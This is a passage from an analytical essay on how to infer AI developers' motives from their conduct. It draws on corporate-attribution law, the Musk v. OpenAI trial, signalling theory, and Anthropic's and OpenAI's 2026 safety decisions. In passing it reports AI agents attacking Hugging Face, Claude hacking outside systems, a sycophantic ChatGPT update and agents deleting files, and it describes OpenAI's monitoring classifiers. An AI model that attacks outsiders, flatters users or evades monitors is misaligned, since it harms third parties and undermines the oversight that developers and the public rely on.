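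Critics answer that the members still control the result, because they can vote strategically. Director B wants to release the model and can see that the first two votes will lead the board to withhold it. If B falsely votes that the model is *not* dangerous, the board resolves by two votes to one that it is safe and releases it. To explain this decision we need to know what B wanted, and treating the board as a single agent hides that.

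Strategic voting also makes it harder to learn a company's motives from leaked documents. The minutes would record that the board believed the model was safe, though only Director C believed it.

### Shorthand or useful fiction

Some sceptics think "OpenAI wants to win" is shorthand for "the people who control OpenAI want to win". This reading is simple and often more informative. For example, we learn more about OpenAI in 2017 from knowing that Brockman's faction usually beat Amodei's than from hearing that the company had mixed feelings.

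However, the shorthand doesn't always describe a shared belief. When the three directors release their model after a single vote, "the board thought it was fine to release" doesn't describe what they all believed, because B thought a delay would be useless, C thought the model was safe, and A disagreed with both.

*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) considers another possibility, that group agency is a fiction. A fiction can still be useful. People who play chess against a computer often predict its next move by asking what it wants, without supposing that it really wants anything. Similarly, an investor can predict that Google will defend its search business without interviewing thousands of its employees.

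Many defenders of group agency reply that something *is* an agent if we can explain and predict its behaviour better by treating it as one. On this view, a "fiction" that kept giving the best predictions would be true. Whether it does so depends on the organisation. A company with settled policies and a stable board is easier to treat as a single agent than a company whose executives are fighting for control.

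In a large company, the three parts of an attitude to safety may also belong to different people. Testers estimate the danger, executives decide how much it matters, and the finance department works out how long a delay the company can afford. If the testers' report never reaches the executives, the company may release a dangerous model even though everyone involved cared about safety and did their job. A critic could fairly call the company careless, but would be wrong to conclude that someone there knowingly chose money over safety.

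### How courts decide what a company knew

Many laws apply only to someone who acted knowingly or intentionally, so judges have developed several ways to attribute a state of mind to a company, even though philosophers still disagree about whether a company can have one.

English courts have traditionally looked for a senior person who had the required state of mind and could be called the company's directing mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but ran out of the cheaper packs, and its manager failed to notice that the shelves held only full-price ones. The House of Lords decided that he was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's own.

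This method suits a small family business, where the owner makes most of the decisions, but works badly for a large company whose harmful acts result from procedures and scattered decisions. Cheong argues in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that English law has no stable framework for such cases. The method may also encourage executives to avoid finding things out, for example by not reading safety reports so that they can't be said to have known what was in them.

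American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

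The equivalent at an AI company might involve three people. A tester knows that a new agent sometimes deletes files when it gets stuck. An engineer knows that the backup system is switched off for new customers. A sales manager knows that a hospital will start using the agent on Monday. If we pool their knowledge, the company knows that it is putting the hospital's records at risk, even though no single employee knows this.

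Pooling what different employees know is a poor way to find a company's motive, since a company can't have acted *because of* a danger that nobody had noticed. But if employees often fail to put together what they know, we can ask why managers haven't given them a better way to share it.

### Intentions in systems and policies

The Australian law professor Elise Bant has proposed a third method, which she calls systems intentionality. Bant (2022), in *Catching the corporate conscience*, argues that a company reveals its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses, which may differ from its official ones. She presents this as a departure from methods that look for a guilty individual.

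Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, uses the example of a cook to explain the idea. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows that they intend to bake a cake, even if a helper who beats the eggs is daydreaming or secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, we might accept that it was a mistake, but if this happens every week and the cook never changes the recipe, we should conclude that the cook wants to make pancakes.

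Bant draws several rules from this. We should assume that a company knows the main features of a system it runs successfully, and the company should have to prove any mistake it claims to have made. The steps it leaves out count as well as those it includes, and so does its response when it learns that the system has done harm.

Two judges of Australia's highest court used this kind of reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It knew that some people might enrol without realising it, or enrol in courses that didn't suit them. It removed safeguards against this from its enrolment process, so more of these people were likely to still be enrolled on the date when the college could claim their fees. The two judges found that the college had acted knowingly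 and intentionally, and they didn't have to identify an individual whose state of mind counted as the college's. Bant says much will depend on how later courts read the case.

The three methods can lead to different conclusions about the same event. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering to users, is a good test because OpenAI and its employees have described how it happened.

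| Where the court looks | What it would ask | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officers | Did the executives who approved the update expect it to flatter users? | Their messages, notes of meetings and testimony |
| Employees' pooled knowledge | Did staff know enough between them to foresee the problem? | Testers' doubts about the tone, and researchers' work on related problems |
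| Systems and policies | What did the release process check for and reward? | The lack of a flattery test before release, the use of daily return rates to measure success, and what OpenAI changed afterwards |

OpenAI's executives may not have expected the update to flatter people as much as it did, though staff collectively probably knew enough to foresee it. The release process favoured whatever users liked in the short term, which supports the critics. But OpenAI withdrew the update and promised stricter checks, so it did at least change its approach.

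Bant's method is the most useful of the three for outsiders, since a company's routines are easier to observe than its executives' thoughts. It has two weaknesses as a guide to motives. First, the intention we infer depends on how we describe the system. OpenAI's routine before a release can be described as a process for finding dangers or as a process for getting models to customers, and both descriptions are accurate. Second, Bant's presumption of knowledge has a legal purpose. It makes sense for a court to require a company to prove its mistake, because the company holds the records. But an observer who wants to know whether OpenAI made a mistake can't conclude from a lack of such proof that it acted knowingly.

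AI makes it harder to attribute motives to a company, because software now makes decisions that employees used to make. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis starts from the theory that if a man with a poor memory relies on a notebook, the notebook is in effect part of his mind. Diamantis argues that courts should sometimes treat a company's algorithms the same way, as if the company knew what was on its servers and intended what its automated systems decided. Otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing employees with software.

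If we applied this to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, we might say that OpenAI intended it. That could be a sensible way to make OpenAI pay for the damage, but it would be misleading about why the attack happened, since no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted it. Bant's approach fits better because she treats automated tools as part of a system the company chose to run. We would then ask what limits OpenAI had set for its agents and what it did when they exceeded them.

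### Musk v. OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of evidence about why OpenAI's founders had started it. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He also wanted Altman off the board.

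The legal question was narrower than the public argument. Musk originally made 26 claims, but OpenAI (2026) told the court shortly before the trial that four remained against it and its executives. The most important claim was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donations for a particular charitable purpose. In an earlier motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that no such trust existed and that Musk had no right to enforce one even if one did.

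Brockman's private journal was the most revealing evidence about motives. In entries from 2017 that became public before the trial, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then switched to a benefit corporation three months later, it would have been a lie. In another, he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the journal out of context.

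Brockman's journal entries are better evidence than a press release, because he did not write them to impress the public. They suggest that he wanted to be rich and that he thought some ways of changing OpenAI would be dishonest. But they may record passing thoughts rather than settled aims, and Brockman was one of eleven founders.

Emails from the same period are awkward for both sides. They show that Musk took part in 2017 discussions about a for-profit company and wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned him that the proposed terms could give him absolute control over AGI. When Musk told the others to leave or carry on as a nonprofit, Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but OpenAI created its for-profit arm less than two years later.

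Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses, including the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. In Bennett and Holmes's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a reporter who covered the trial told PBS that Musk said he had read only the first page of certain documents about OpenAI's plans.

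Brockman's $30 billion shows that the change made him very rich, but not that he supported it for the money. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to compete, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). A founder who cared only about the mission might have accepted that argument and become just as rich. The journal entry about $1 billion makes a financial motive more plausible, but Brockman could have cared about both the money and the mission.

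Each side also attacked the other's motives. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI said that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control and wanted to help his own AI company, xAI. Both accusations could be true. A donor who felt cheated would sue OpenAI, and so would a competitor who wanted to weaken it. Musk's request that the damages go to charity doesn't rule out a competitive motive, since his rival would have lost the money whoever received it. Even if he sued purely to help xAI, OpenAI might still have broken its promise.

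The value of Brockman's journal as evidence depends partly on which theory of company motives is right. If a company's motive is shorthand for the motives of the people who run it, the journal is strong evidence about OpenAI, because Brockman was one of those people. On French's theory, the journal matters much less than the founding documents and the board's decisions. To apply Bant's method, we would look at how OpenAI paid its staff, raised money and approved its projects after 2019.

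### A verdict about timing

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered who was right about OpenAI's purpose. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding immediately and dismissed the claims.

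OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but the court did not find that the company had been faithful to its mission. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says such a verdict concerns "timing, not purpose". Musk went too far when he wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, since the court had not decided that either.

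Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the deadline for suing depended on facts, and substantial evidence supported the jury's view of them. An appeal would probably concern the deadline again.

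A full decision on the charitable trust claim might not have revealed much about motives either. The court would have asked whether Musk's donations came with enforceable conditions and whether OpenAI broke them. Founders can break such conditions for unselfish reasons or keep every legal promise while caring only about money.

### How long a founding purpose lasts

Even if we could prove that OpenAI's founders were sincere in 2015, we still wouldn't know much about OpenAI in 2026, because its people, owners and legal structure have all changed.

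Evidence about a company's founding purpose can quickly lose its value. In an invented example, an observer is 90% sure that a company was safety-minded when it started. Each year there is a 10% chance of a change so large that the founding purpose is no longer evidence of the company's current attitude, and the observer's estimate that it is safety-minded returns to 50%. The chance of no such change in eleven years is 0.9^11, or about 31%.

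estimate today = 31% × 90% + 69% × 50% = about 63%

If the yearly chance of such a change is 20%, the estimate falls to 53%, which is hardly better than a guess made knowing nothing about the founders.

Several changes at OpenAI might qualify. It announced in 2015 that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It has since changed its legal structure twice and replaced most of its board after Altman's dismissal. Musk, Sutskever and many of the early safety researchers have left.

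OpenAI's official description of its mission has changed too. In its tax filing for 2023, the nonprofit said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and repeated that it was unconstrained by a need for financial return. In the filing for 2024, it said only that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new wording may mean less than it seems to, because OpenAI had already used similar words in its 2018 charter. But a company that plans to sell shares can hardly keep saying it is unconstrained by a need for financial return.

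OpenAI has kept some of the people and rules through which a founding purpose can survive. Altman and Brockman still run the company, and the nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors. Anthropic's founding purpose is probably better evidence of its present one, since the company is six years younger and its co-founders still hold a majority of the ordinary votes. But its view of capability research changed under the same founders, as Zarkesh's letter describes.

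At Google DeepMind, too, a commitment changed although a founder stayed. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it in both years, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Hassabis may have changed his mind about the world or adapted to his employer. Either way, anyone still relying on the 2014 promise in 2025 would have been wrong about what Google was willing to do.

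## Which actions say more about a company's motives than its products do?

Google lost little by making its promise to DeepMind's founders or by dropping its public weapons pledge. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without two restrictions, and lost a government contract within days. Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence about motives than Google's promise, because a company that didn't care about the restrictions would probably have kept the contract.

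### Why the cost matters

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an expensive action can reveal what words can't. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1, but employers can't tell them apart when they hire. Both can buy education, which in the example teaches nothing useful. Each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker only ½, because productive workers find studying easier.

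Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker will get the education, because it lets them earn 1 more and they only have to spend 0.75 on it. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn the same extra 1, so they won't. Employers can then tell who is productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect, because everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

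The same reasoning applies to an AI company that delays a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs $400 million in sales, and that the resulting reputation for safety brings in $300 million from customers and recruits. A company indifferent to safety would lose $100 million by delaying, so it releases the model on time. A safety-minded company also values the harm it prevents, say at $200 million, so it counts the delay as a $100 million gain and delays. The delay is evidence of the company's motives because an indifferent company would lose money by it.

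If a reputation for safety were worth $500 million, the indifferent company would gain $100 million by delaying, so both companies would delay. The lost sales would be just as large, but an observer couldn't tell from the delay which company cared about safety.

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, 2006) models people who do good deeds because they care about the result, because someone pays them, or because they want others to think well of them. Observers see the deed but not the mixture of reasons. Praise can persuade more people to do it, but it also gives observers more reason to suspect that any given person did it for the praise.

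In an earlier example, 30% of safety-minded companies and 5% of indifferent ones would accept a costly delay, so a delay raised the chance that a company was safety-minded from 50% to 86%. If the prospect of praise led 60% of safety-minded companies and 40% of indifferent ones to accept it, the chance would rise only to 60%. Frontier developers do benefit from appearing careful, since business customers want a supplier they can trust and many researchers want a careful employer. A company's actions when it expects no audience can therefore be better evidence of its motives than a sacrifice it announces.

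### "Decoding Intentions"

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They described four kinds of costly signal, which scholars of international relations had used to explain how governments convince one another:

- *Tying hands* means making a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. An AI company might publish the conditions under which it will stop training.
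- *Sunk costs* are costs that a company pays at the start and can't recover, such as the price of rebuilding its data centres to resist theft.
- *Instalment costs* continue into the future, like the cost of monitoring every training run.
- *Reducible costs* are high at first, but the company can lower them by its own efforts. A slow manual safety test becomes cheaper if the company learns to automate it.

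Imbrie and his colleagues compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a frank account of GPT-4's dangers, but the researchers thought its release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed that signal by making competitors hurry. Anthropic had kept its first Claude model off the market until another company released a similar product. The researchers saw this delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

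Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising a rival, and told colleagues it could harm the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board, and that they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him by then. They fired him in November 2023.

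Altman's concern was reasonable, because regulators may give extra weight to criticism from a company's own director. But the dispute shows how much OpenAI valued its reputation for safety, which is a reason to discount the signals that it and its rivals send. Anthropic's delay, the paper's example, was a real sacrifice, but it is less convincing now because, by Zarkesh's account, the company later came to see pushing the frontier as desirable.

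To judge more recent actions, it helps to ask what the company gave up, whether a company indifferent to safety would have done the same, whether the company could reverse the action, and whether outsiders could check it.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

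Anthropic lost about two months of general sales of Mythos, its strongest model, by delaying the release. The loss was probably smaller than it looked, because the company was short of compute and could use the chips that would have run Mythos to serve customers of its other models. Announcing that the model was too dangerous to release was also good publicity, because it implied that the model was very capable.

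A company indifferent to safety might well have delayed Mythos too. If criminals had used it to attack every major browser, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and a furious government, and some of the victims would have been its own investors and suppliers. Anthropic could also end the delay at any time. But outsiders could see that the public had no access, and software makers could confirm that the flaws were real. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes cyberattacks seriously, but only modest evidence that it would give up revenue when caution did not also serve its own interests.

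### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said the dispute had nothing to do with these limits. Platformer finds this hard to believe, because the law places few constraints on what the government may do with AI. Three unions had already sued the government over alleged AI surveillance of people's political views.

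The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than a tenth of what Claude Code alone was then earning in a year. The greater danger was the Pentagon's threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could frighten away other customers. Anthropic knew of the threat before it refused. This matters because how much an action shows about a company's motives depends on what the company expects to lose when it acts, not on what it ends up losing.

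The Pentagon carried out its threat, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Both cases were about what the government may do, so the rulings don't establish why Anthropic refused.

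Anthropic also gained from its refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and many AI researchers admired the decision. An indifferent company might have refused in the hope of such gains, but that would have been a strange gamble when the government could restrict its sales. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, although it said its contract included similar limits. Of the recent actions discussed here, Anthropic's refusal is the hardest to explain by self-interest.

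The refusal is evidence about only a narrow set of values, though. A company could refuse to help with surveillance and still take large risks with self-improving AI. Anthropic also did not refuse military work in general. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

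### A promise that Anthropic took back

In the same month as the refusal, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while less careful ones went ahead "could result in a world that is less safe".

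The new policy still requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of planned safeguards. Anthropic's board and its trust must approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that it adds little to the risk its rivals already pose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the approvals an improvement, but finds almost nothing that would force Anthropic to hold back a model. Anthropic promises a "strong argument" for safety only when it is in the lead, and it decides whether the argument is strong. If rivals have good safety measures, it promises to match them. The policy does not cover what he considers the most likely case, a close competitor with worse safety measures.

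A promise constrains a company only if breaking it would seriously harm the company. Critics called Anthropic's change a betrayal, but nine months later investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If breaking this promise did Anthropic so little harm, observers should put less trust in the next one.

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause alone is weak evidence that it stopped caring about safety. An indifferent company would have been glad to drop the commitment, but a worried one might also have dropped it after coming to believe that a lone pause would do harm. Anthropic also announced the change openly, when it could have kept the wording and quietly interpreted it more loosely. And the change hardly distinguishes Anthropic from its rivals, since the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause alone.

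### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused alone in the summer of 2026, when it halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). A month later, Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) noted that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

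OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute it used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, so even $15 million was less than three hours of planned spending. Work on products and some other research continued, although a significant number of jobs involving its new model, Astra, were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, the month it announced the pause. That number could rise even if the most important experiments were on hold, but it doesn't suggest that research as a whole slowed much.

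The monitoring is a more lasting expense. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each token, and pass anything worrying to slower and more expensive systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert OpenAI's staff, who must stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference (running the models) that it monitors. If that inference took a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total. OpenAI told Constantin that it would not charge customers for the monitoring.

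A company indifferent to safety would probably also have halted that training for two weeks, since another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits and new laws. It would have had less reason to pause its largest run indefinitely, so that decision is better evidence of concern. But outsiders could not see how valuable the run was, or whether OpenAI had been ready to start it. One commenter in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a forum discussion, suspected that the pause was an excuse for disappointing finances. The commenter gave no evidence, but an outsider couldn't easily disprove it.

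In September OpenAI promised to "slow or stop" when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had not supported before. The promise would constrain OpenAI more if someone else decided which risks were unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI at least stop letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers.

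### Letting evaluators in

Amodei's September promise to admit outside evaluators addresses the problem that outsiders can't check what companies do. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees got equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without the company's permission. Anthropic can still make them remove sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

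Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this is far from enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

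Karpf adds that pay could corrupt the arrangement. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs, and if they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people invested in the company. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

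The first results support both sides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was embarrassing because Anthropic's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down, a contrast ABC News put in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

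Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions in the month that Anthropic's shares began trading, when an evaluator under the company's control would have had trouble publishing them. But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. The finding about speed was also embarrassing mainly to people who want a slowdown, and it might have pleased investors.

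Inviting evaluators in is riskier for a company that is hiding something than for one that isn't, as Spence's theory of signalling requires. The signal weakens if the company can remove damaging material or end the arrangement. Anthropic could do either, but METR may say when Anthropic has removed something, and people would notice if the evaluators left.

### Two lists

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin listed nine things that he thought called Anthropic's commitment to safety into question. Amodei answered with a list of things the company had done for safety over the same year at commercial cost, and said these "far outweigh" Calvin's. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

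Four of Calvin's items concern growth, such as the compute deals and Claude's lead role in 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. These items are accurate, but they are consistent with almost any motive. He also criticises the revised scaling policy and a separate compliance framework, which he says has no binding rules for models the company uses internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary flexibility, and he may be right, but a binding commitment requires a company to give up some flexibility.

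Amodei concedes that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. One is the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Another is a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders' systems. The letter, later withdrawn in part, blamed a misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Congressman Greg Casar had asked about such incidents in August. Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions.

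The last action is a draft federal AI law that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that *Politico* published on 16 October. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but it would also override parts of state law. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that the government needs to stop a frontier model first and argue afterwards. After the backlash, Anthropic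 said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The draft law is Calvin's strongest evidence because Anthropic wrote it for a small audience. Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests that such actions deserve extra weight, since the company could expect no public praise or blame for them. But lobbyists also circulate compromises, so the draft may show what Anthropic thought could pass rather than what it wanted.

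Amodei's list includes the Mythos delay, the clash with the Pentagon, and support for SB 53, California's transparency law. Fortune (2025) confirms that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the law, while David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was publicly attacking the company. (Lehane now counts the law among those OpenAI has supported.) Backing the law carried real political risk, but it mostly requires the kind of disclosure that Anthropic already made, so Anthropic had to change less than some rivals did to comply.

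Amodei also cites the filters that stop Claude helping anyone build a biological weapon. They use compute and sometimes block harmless questions from scientists. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with the company's contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself. The lapse shows that the company was less careful than Amodei's list implies, though not that its safeguards for the public were fake.

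Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies cost it several hundred million dollars, according to an estimate Amodei gave in February. Its support for export controls on chips is weaker evidence of concern about safety, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. The most expensive of these actions is its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of all its shares, the gift was worth about $75 billion at the public offering price. The gift is very generous, but it doesn't show that the company builds AI carefully.

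Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Both lists are mostly accurate, but Calvin and Amodei each picked examples to support a conclusion, so counting the items can't settle what Anthropic's motives are. Several of Amodei's examples may also have a single explanation. Anthropic sells to cautious businesses, so it might make repeated sacrifices to protect a reputation for caution even if that reputation were all it wanted.

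Suppose a company is equally likely to be safety-minded, concerned only with its reputation, or completely indifferent. A safety-minded company has a 60% chance of making any given sacrifice, a company concerned only with its reputation has a 50% chance, and an indifferent one has a 10% chance. Each decision is independent. After five sacrifices in a row, an observer can practically rule out complete indifference, but there is still a 29% chance that the company cares only about its reputation. To distinguish a safety-minded company from one that cares only about its reputation, the observer needs an action that would help safety and *hurt* the company's reputation, or one that the company never expected anyone to see.

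### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Researchers collected public documents and the companies' answers to a survey up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the results for the five developers discussed here.

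| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B |
| **OpenAI** | C | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | 2.01 | D | C− |
| **Meta** | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| **xAI** | F | 0.65 | F | F |

No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", meaning its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The index is useful because it covers the same questions for every company, so a company can't choose its own examples as Amodei did. It also records actions that contradict executives' public statements.

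But the institute can't verify what companies tell it, and admits that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Not answering the survey counts against a company, and xAI did not answer it. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute organised that call, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute's own views. The evidence also predates OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

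Even a perfect grade for conduct would not reveal a company's motives. All five of these companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A company would do this whether it cared about safety or only wanted to avoid a fine. The more effective a law is at making companies comply, the less their compliance shows about their motives.

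METR examines how dangerous a company's models are. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

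Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Cotra explains that such judgments remain uncertain because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and because a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the tests.

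Companies with almost any motive can pose a low risk. Even an indifferent company poses little danger if its models are too weak to do much harm. A company that worries constantly about safety may pose a great deal of danger if it builds the most powerful model in the world. If Anthropic's models become much more capable while its safeguards stay the same, METR's estimate of the risk should rise, even if everyone at the company cares as much about safety as before.

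## Is it fair to blame developers for motives read from their products?

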